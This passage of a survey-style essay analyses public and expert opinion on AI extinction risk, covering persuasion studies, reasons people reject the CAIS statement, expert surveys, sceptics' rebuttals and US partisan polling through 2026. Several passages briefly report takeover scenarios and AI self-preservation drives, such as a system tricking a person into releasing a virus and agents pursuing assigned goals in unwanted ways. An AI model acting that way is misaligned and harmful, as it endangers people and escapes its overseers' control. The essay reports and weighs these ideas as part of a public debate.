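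The guests had misjudged their listener, and other advocates may well make the same mistake. But the official already believed in the danger, so the story isn't evidence that a confident manner persuades people who don't.

Soares's other evidence was the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that other groups responded less well. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but this is weak evidence that the subject has stopped being embarrassing, because they wouldn't repeat the praise in public.

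He also recounted a disagreement about SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it in 2024, one of the people who helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and should have asked for less. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Opponents had attacked the bill as ordinary red tape that would help China or protect big companies, and he thought that asking only for annual reports had made talk of extinction sound insincere. He acknowledged that the evidence fitted both views.

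"Courage" here covers both what speakers say and how they say it. Soares said in a footnote that he was criticising what people say, not their tone, and he accepted that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. Yet he also advised speakers not to act ashamed, which is a matter of manner. One reader agreed with him about shame, but thought it a mistake to act as if a belief is obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. None of the five studies compared an embarrassed speaker with a confident one, so the advice about manner is untested.

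### What happens when someone argues back?

The Existential Risk Observatory, AI Impacts, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares all collected their final answers in the same session as the warning, so none of them measured whether the effect lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such an effect had lasted. If the same were true of its own participants, the average rise in their estimates would have shrunk from 6.8 points to about 3.4. The lawmakers' signatures are more durable, but a politician can lose interest in a statement without removing their name from it.

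People's reactions to hearing only one side also can't show whether the issue would become controversial once they had heard the other. Similarly, most jurors would lean towards a guilty verdict if the trial ended after the prosecution's speech.

Engagious did test an opposing script, and participants found its arguments weak. They doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But these claims were about AI's benefits, so participants could reject them all without hearing any argument that people will stay in control of AI.

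At Harvard, Kestin did raise objections to the central argument. He asked, for example, whether systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Newcomers still became more worried on average, but they heard these objections from a moderator, and the book's author was there to answer them.

AI Impacts tested the effect of unanswered counter-arguments almost by accident, by listing them under each argument in its first round. Of the 40 participants who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. People often lowered their estimates even though they said they found the argument fairly compelling. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in eighty. When AI Impacts removed the counter-arguments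 from later rounds, estimates rose on average.

Forty people is a small sample, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counter-arguments, so something else about the first round may have caused the difference. Even so, the evidence that a few written objections made people less worried is statistically stronger than the evidence from the main round of 500 that the arguments alone made people more worried. One reader proposed adding a reply beneath each counter-argument, which might raise estimates again or only cancel the objection's effect.

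## Who disputes the risk, and on what grounds?

AI Impacts gave its participants the counter-arguments that seemed to lower their estimates. To learn what objections people raise on their own, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans on Prolific in 2023 and asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, and why. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, covers the 342 participants (31 per cent) who disagreed. The researchers did not weight the sample to match the population.

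One researcher sorted the written answers into themes, and a second checked the sorting and coded the answers again. An answer could count towards several themes.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What people wrote, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe us out, though it may do other harm |
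| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is nowhere near that dangerous |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI, so it will do as they say |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no feelings or consciousness |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | People have watched too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

More than a third of these people objected that the statement ranked AI too high. One person said, "It's not nuclear war bad". The statement was open to that objection because it mentioned AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could want strict rules for AI and still find the comparison absurd.

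Of the younger half of the group, 43 per cent said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of the older half. The researchers found this while exploring the data, so it needs confirming. But it could help explain why young adults were the most worried about AI in YouGov's 2023 poll, yet the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement.

Almost half of those who disagreed (36 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7 per cent) ranked other problems higher or said that AI wasn't a threat yet, including 7.9 per cent who gave both reasons. The second objection could stop applying as AI improves. One respondent thought the danger was far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message.

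Unfamiliarity with the argument is clearest in the answers about control, feelings and bodies, which together account for at most 14 per cent of those who disagreed. Some people thought AI would have no reason to take over because it feels no emotion, but the usual argument doesn't depend on emotion, since any goal can give a system a reason to gather power.

It is harder to find people who have considered the risk and rejected it. About 80 people, 7 per cent of those surveyed, wrote that AI would not cause extinction, and many of them gave no reason. One who had clearly considered it remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

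This sorting is rough, because you can't tell from a short answer how much thought went into it. Rethink Priorities also warned that the stated reasons may be rationalisations. People often don't know why they hold a view, and answering their objection may not change their minds. The people who agreed with the statement didn't explain themselves more fully, and many just repeated that AI was risky.

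None of the themes concerned the motives of AI companies or the neglect of harms that AI already causes, which are two of the main objections experts and commentators raise. So in 2023, their arguments seem to have barely reached the members of the public who disagreed.

### Tools or agents?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimated probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

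Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that its owners could always turn it off and that others exaggerated the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Those who held the first view also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

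| Statement, slightly shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
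| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Field rounds the first figure to 78 per cent in the abstract. It is the share of experts who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, not the share who expect a catastrophe. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 per cent of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that people generally overstate them. Those beliefs are compatible, just as you can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want engineers to worry about them.

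The last figure also makes the public's reasons harder to sort. Rethink Priorities suspected that people who thought AI would always stay under human control had misunderstood it, but more than a third of the experts Field surveyed believed an off switch would always work.

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of AI researchers in December 2024. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the 1,489 respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 18 per cent on average, with a median of 10 per cent. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted responded, and those who find the question silly may be the least likely to answer.

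In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, so we can infer very little about extinction from this result.

### Would the sceptics worry if they read more?

Field asked the experts how well they knew some ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The abstract says only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in the detailed results that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of the term or knew it only by name.

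The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms. Field inferred that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

I put little weight on that inference, partly because the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

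Worry could also lead to familiarity, since researchers who fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than colleagues who find that fear silly.

The few safety researchers in the sample could also have produced most of the correlation alone. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and answers about familiarity varied about as much as answers about risk, the correlation would be about −0.2 even with no link between familiarity and concern among the other respondents.

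Experts can also accept an idea without being familiar with the term for it. 63 per cent of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so at least 14 per cent accepted something very like the idea while barely knowing its name.

Field ran one experiment to test cause and effect, randomly giving people one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, and a five-minute extract can't replace knowing a body of research, so the result doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as a cause.

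Among the public, concern about AI doesn't seem to depend much on general knowledge of it. Travis M., in *Study Report*, surveyed 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025 and found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were. The concerns ranged from deepfakes to superintelligence, though, and someone can know a lot about chatbots without having heard the case for AI catastrophe.

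### "It's science fiction"

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research behind today's AI, is the most prominent expert to dismiss the danger. On a visit to Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI taking over the world was science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce knowledge people already have. He also expected AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system would suddenly appear and take charge.

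A common reply is that the worried researchers aren't thinking of the films. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* explains that most of them fear systems that pursue a goal at people's expense, or people who use AI to create something like a new virus. This answers the comparison to films but not LeCun's argument that progress will be gradual. If he is right, engineers can learn from small failures before they face a large one.

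The two sides interpret the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face differently. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the company had designed their enclosures badly. He called such incidents totally preventable. People who fear a catastrophe could accept most of this, since they worry about systems that pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody wanted. They would doubt only that engineers can keep building good enough enclosures as systems become more capable.

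Other sceptics question how software could kill everyone. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, granted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that superintelligent machines would presumably exist one day. But Marcus argued that even a hostile one would need a way to kill every person, and had never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would do so.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagined a system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, and Nate Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that the order of the steps, the temperature and much else would have to be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. His point counts against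 any single plan but is weaker against a system that could make many attempts. Anyone arguing that a system could do this would still have to show that people wouldn't stop it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that a scientific claim has to be possible to prove or disprove. Evan Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is hard to test because he could be right about the odds even if humanity survives to 2036. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down, but a positive result wouldn't show that any system could kill everyone.

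### "It's a sales pitch"

Some of the British lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed suspected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. Many commentators made the same charge after the September 2026 warnings. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and considers the companies themselves and the damage they do to the environment the greater threat. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power.

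LeCun thinks the opposite, and called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". But according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, an Argentine report on his views, he has a related worry that large companies will shape the rules on AI to protect themselves from new competitors.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered these charges together. His best evidence is that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was debating what to do about superintelligence in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he didn't work in the technology industry. Others risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

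Alexander also claimed that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cited the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of the researchers, most of them academics, put the danger at 10 per cent or more. This shows that worry is common outside the companies, but not that outsiders worry as much as insiders, because he gave no separate figure for company staff.

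Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the warnings could lead to pauses in development just when the companies need to grow and go public. It also notes that whistleblowers can gain book deals and podcast appearances, though this doesn't make them wrong.

These replies mostly defend the insiders' sincerity, which Marcus accepts. He still thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money whenever they hear it.

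People who warn about AI may profit from the fear they raise, but that doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Yann LeCun, who disputes the risk, also has money at stake because he runs an AI company.

### "It distracts from real harms"

In 2023 the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes and disputes the editors' statement.

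Hoes and Gilardi tested whether it does so among ordinary readers. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines and their opening lines. One group read about catastrophe, one about present harms and one about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

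The table shows how much the headlines about existential threats changed people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | First study to ask | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

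After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only three of these eight changes, all increases, were clearly more than chance: both in the first row and the first in the second row. The fall of 0.42 came very close, and if it were real it would support the critics. But the larger study in June addressed the same question and found no fall.

Hoes's sympathies probably don't explain the result, since she called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* describes that phrase as obnoxious.

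These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines, but the critics were often talking about lawmakers, funders and newsrooms. A parliament has limited time, so one harm could crowd out another there even if individuals rate every harm highly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the best-known American policy from that period, doesn't suggest much crowding out. It followed months of warnings about extinction and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

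### What reaches the public

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) observed that developers had argued about these dangers for decades, but that the September 2026 warnings had caught many non-experts' attention. Marcus's reproduction of Hubinger's post shows 37 million views.

Estimates of the risk can lose details when they are repeated. Hubinger gave his figure for the next ten years, while Jacob Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article combined the two into a more than 10 per cent chance "this decade", which had only about four years left. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median researcher saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". The AI Impacts question also covered futures in which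 people survive but permanently lose power.

Insiders' estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure alongside one of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, who gave no date, and a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Readers who see only the numbers may overestimate how much the three people disagree, or assume that they have a method for calculating the odds.

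News outlets often present the dispute as a debate between two opponents. TVW set Scher against LeCun, and Zeteo published an essay by Soares the day before it published Marx's. Audiences hear both arguments this way, but they don't learn how many experts hold each view. The format also leaves little room for someone like Marcus, who believes that the insiders are sincere and expects superintelligence eventually, but doesn't expect human extinction by 2030. Big Technology complained that only two opinions were getting through, that AI may well kill us all and that the people who say so are doing marketing.

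With warnings coming from inside the companies, the side raising concerns clearly became easier to hear, but no one appears to have counted the voices in the coverage to see whether the balance changed. In 2023, the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found a research non-profit, warned of a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Palisade Research, another non-profit, then published interviews with 12 current and former staff of the leading AI companies. Palisade admitted that it had found them through its own contacts and that they didn't represent their colleagues.

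There is some sign of wider support among researchers. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy and doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was.

Sceptics kept making their case, and LeCun's interviews reached audiences as far away as Argentina and South Korea, but much of the argument that reached the public was about why the insiders were speaking. Accusing a company of trying to scare people takes almost no knowledge, whereas judging Xing's objection takes some biology. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described mostly left-leaning critics of AI making this accusation by reflex within days of Coxon's resignation, and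 criticised it as too easy, even though it might be partly true. Rethink Priorities found no such theme in the public's answers in 2023, and nobody appears to have asked the same question since the warnings of 2026.

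## Does the risk divide people by party?

Liberals as a whole grew more concerned about AI ending humanity between 2023 and September 2026, although left-leaning critics were quick to call that month's warnings a sales pitch. In 2023, conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to tell YouGov they were concerned. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely to say so, because the share of liberals who were concerned had risen 19 points while the share of conservatives had barely changed. A rise that large would be more than twice the margin of error even if only 250 liberals had answered each time.

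That is the best evidence of a political divide over AI catastrophe itself. Annual surveys covered AI in general, and they show that the two parties reversed positions.

### The worried party used to be the Republicans

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports six years of answers to a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. A negative party gap means that more Republicans than Democrats were concerned.

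| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 | Biden |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 | Biden |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 | Biden |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 | Biden |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 | Trump |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 | Trump |

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI. The parties were about equally concerned in the 2025 survey, but that survey alone doesn't show that concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans.

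Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It has hardly changed among moderates in either party.

The gap between the parties on jobs also reversed, mainly because Democrats' expectations changed. In 2024, 58 per cent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 70 per cent of Republicans. In 2026, the figures were 75 and 68 per cent.

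### Why 2025 looked so calm

Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* found that political views had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern in the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, and concluded that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." Conservatives were slightly less worried about two of the survey's 16 dangers, inequality and discrimination. They were about as worried as everyone else about people handing more and more control to AI systems, a danger close to the gradual version of AI catastrophe.

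But this study could easily have missed a modest divide. Its statistical model included three overlapping measures of conservatism (overall, economic and social), and each can look unimportant because the other two carry much of the same information. Travis M. also checked the 16 dangers one at a time, but the article reported only correlations above 0.15. A correlation just under that could still mean that the more liberal half of the sample was nearly 10 percentage points more likely than the conservative half to show above-average worry, so a gap like the 7 points Pew found in 2026 would have been too small to report.

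The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) also called AI "relatively nonpartisan", because 84 per cent of Republicans, 85 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of independents saw it as risky for society. Those figures include people who said "somewhat" risky, so they can hide large differences in how much people fear AI. Agreement this high in every group also leaves little room for a party gap. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), an analysis of an Ipsos survey, likewise found in February that Republicans and Democrats held largely the same views.

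By late 2025, Fox News polls of registered voters had shown the first signs of a split. In November, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call AI a good thing for their jobs, their daily lives and society. A month later, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry had risen by 13 points among liberals, 10 among Democrats and 11 among independents. If Democrats and Republicans each made up a little under half of the voters, worry among Republicans would have risen by only about 3 points.

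### Two polls in the same fortnight

In late February and early March 2026, two pollsters asked about the most extreme dangers and got opposite results.

Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters how concerned they were that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned. Concern was highest among conservatives, at 58 per cent of Republicans, 61 per cent of people who support Trump's MAGA movement and 63 per cent of very conservative voters. If Republicans made up 45 per cent of the sample, the share among all other voters was about 47 per cent, roughly 11 points lower than among Republicans.

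When YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about "a technology" ending the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned, a gap of nine points. The two polls overlapped by two days, so the news is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference between them.

The wording of the risk can probably divide people by party. Being controlled by AI is a threat to freedom and perhaps to the moral order, and in YouGov's survey Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values (75 per cent to 63). Democrats were far more concerned about its effect on the environment (75 per cent to 39). YouGov's question didn't mention AI, so Democrats could have been thinking of other technologies, such as coal-fired power stations.

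Neither party had a settled position on AI catastrophe in early 2026. Trump's strongest supporters were among those most afraid of an AI takeover, so being a Republican did not yet mean dismissing the danger.

### By autumn every gap pointed the same way

From September, Democrats were more worried than Republicans in each of the main polls that published results by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the results of an Economist/YouGov question on how serious AI's risks were. The table also covers the Politico poll and two October polls, one by ABC News and the Washington Post and one by AP-NORC. Politico's pollster grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, so its rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters.

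| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | +11 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| ABC/Washington Post, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
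| ABC/Washington Post, October | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | +30 |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About +25 |

Commentators on both sides thought the Politico poll showed agreement about the danger. *Poll* (2026), in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, said the two sides had "the same fear" but differed over what to do. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, in the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, said there was little difference between Republicans and Democrats.

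The figures Blaze Media printed don't fit that reading very well. On each side, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which may be why the sides looked so alike. But 26 per cent of Harris voters saw a "significant" risk, compared with 17 per cent of Trump voters, and adding the "moderate" answers widens the gap to 11 points. The gap on a pause was 14 points. If each side had about 700 people, each of those two gaps has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 3-point difference between them is too small to show that the sides disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger.

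A pause looks more divisive by party if you also count opposition. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58 per cent to 28, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44 to 40.

The party divide also depends on the remedy. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A treaty to slow AI down would therefore probably split the parties more than domestic safety tests would. The conservative men in Engagious' focus groups who feared that nothing would constrain China shared this reservation about international coordination.

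The October polls suggest that AI catastrophe divides the parties less than some of AI's more familiar effects do. The Pulse of NH reports that in the ABC poll, the partisan gap was nearly twice as large for inequality as for extinction. The gap was 13 points for the risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions, which majorities of both parties rated as high. Inequality was a partisan subject long before AI, so Democrats and Republicans could answer that question without thinking much about AI.

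Most of the disagreement is within the parties, despite the 16-point gap between them. Four in ten Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with a quarter of Republicans. Party affiliation would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

Age doesn't explain the gap either, although young adults lean Democratic and dislike AI more. In the same poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. If a quarter of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans were under 30, that 12-point difference would account for about 1 point of the 16-point party gap on the question.

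### What leaders told their followers

In September 2026, politicians began taking clear positions on AI catastrophe. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, and he called the warnings a "hoax".

A loyal partisan would know what to think from those two cues, but other cues contradicted them. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. A Republican who followed Bannon rather than the president would have become more worried. Trump himself later met the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which seems inconsistent with the danger being a hoax.

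Common Dreams also quotes Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator who wanted to "pump the brakes" on the most advanced AI and said this "should not be a partisan issue". In the same message, he accused the Trump administration of ignoring the danger as part of an unspoken deal with the technology investors who had funded the president's campaign. A Republican would probably remember the accusation better than the appeal to unity.

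In Zaller's model, partisans who follow politics diverge in their opinions when their leaders disagree. Liberals heard warnings from Sanders and Van Hollen, and their concern about human survival was far above its 2023 level. Conservatives heard warnings from Bannon and others but also heard Trump dismiss the risk, and their concern was about the same as in 2023. Trump's dismissal may have cancelled out the warnings, or conservatives may not have reacted to any of these messages.

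The timing fits this account only in part. Democrats were already the more worried party when Pew finished its survey in June, three months before Sanders's bill, so the September cues can't have caused the gap. They could have widened it, but the two polls that might show this used different questions. Politico found a gap of 11 points, and the Economist and YouGov found one of 24 a few days later, after Trump's "hoax" remark. One poll asked about the destruction of humanity and the other about AI's risks in general, which could explain the whole difference.

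A better test would be to repeat the Fox News question about AI taking control of humans. If cues matter, MAGA supporters should have become less worried since March. No one appears to have published a repeat.

### Is it about AI or about the president?

Perhaps people just feel safer with a new technology when their own party runs the government, and aren't following anyone's argument about AI. Pew's table fits this idea well. Republicans were more worried in all four years under Biden, and Democrats were more worried in 2026, under Trump. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when Trump replaced Biden, Republican concern fell by 5 points and Democratic concern rose by 5.

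This explanation also applies to the early years, when the parties differed by 14 points even though there was no national argument about AI. Cues from political elites can't easily explain that gap, though some conservatives may have distrusted Silicon Valley.

Other surveys show signs of the same attitude. In YouGov's March survey, 50 per cent of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly, a difference that could be chance. But 80 per cent of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58 per cent of Republicans. The gap was 5 points on the first question and 22 on the second, which mentioned the government, and in the summer of 2026 that meant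 Trump's government. Democrats also tend to favour regulation whoever is president, so some of the gap would exist anyway.

Two results count against the idea that voters worry less about AI when their own party holds the presidency. In March 2026, over a year into Trump's second term, Republicans were more afraid than other voters of AI taking control of humans. The share of Republicans expecting fewer jobs also barely changed between 2024 and 2026, despite Trump's return, while the Democratic share rose by 17 points.

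The two explanations would be easiest to tell apart if Trump changed his mind, announced that superintelligence could kill everyone, and backed strict limits. Republicans would become more worried if they take their cues from him, but would stay calm if they trust him to deal with the risk. His meeting with the company heads was a small step in that direction, and Republicans were still much less worried than Democrats in October. But a voluntary promise from companies is too mild a cue to show which explanation is right.

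The president's party probably explains the switch in 2025 better. It doesn't explain why the gap was still growing a year later under the same president, and by then politicians and candidates were arguing about data centres, jobs and regulation. Van Hollen's accusation suggests a link between the two explanations. If Democrats came to see AI companies as Trump's allies, their dislike of him would have spread to AI.

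Comparisons with other countries would help, because Trump's cues should matter less there. According to Digi24, people in the six countries Politico polled wanted a pause whatever their political leaning. Supporters of different parties could still differ as much as they do in the US, since even Trump voters were slightly more likely to favour a pause than to oppose it.

### Are attentive people further apart?

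If followers learn their position from leaders, the party gap should be widest among people who pay close attention to politics.

Annenberg's surveys nearly allow this test, but the published tables break down the answers by party and by use of AI separately. They don't compare, for example, the views of Democrats who had heard a lot with those of Republicans who had heard a lot.

The published totals don't show whether the parties differ more among people who had heard a lot. In June and July, 48 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans had heard "a lot" or "a great deal". The parties differed by 5 points in the share who expected AI to harm the country. That gap could have been the same whether or not people had heard a lot, or it could have been about 12 points among those who had and zero among everyone else.

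How much people have heard about AI is also a poor measure of how closely they follow politics. The heaviest AI users had heard the most, yet only 29 per cent of them expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. A programmer who uses AI all day could know a lot about it without knowing what Sanders or Trump had said. Annenberg could run a fairer test if it also asked its panel how closely they followed politics.

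For now, the closest substitute is Pew's finding that nearly all the change in opinion came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Zaller's model predicts this, because people with strong ideological views tend to follow politics more closely than moderates do. But the same people also feel more strongly about presidents, so the finding fits the other explanation too.

### Neither party has won the argument

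Voters who were unhappy with Trump's record on AI didn't automatically trust the Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The 67 per cent must include a good number of Republicans.

Earlier polls had similar results. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from around the start of March in which 33 per cent of registered voters called both parties inadequate on AI and another 24 per cent saw little difference between them, leaving at most 43 per cent who preferred one party. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 51 per cent of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Almost everyone in the Fox poll named a party, presumably including many who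 would have chosen "neither" in NBC's.

The Democrats' lead on AI came partly from independents, who favoured them by 54 to 46 per cent, and partly from the 13 per cent of Republicans who also preferred them.

When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, only 11 per cent chose the president, while 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. If voters don't expect presidents to control AI, they have less reason to choose between parties over it.

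Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. But Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. A Republican who wants both to keep AI under human control and to beat China has to decide which matters more when someone proposes a pause in AI development.

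### How worried voters voted in November

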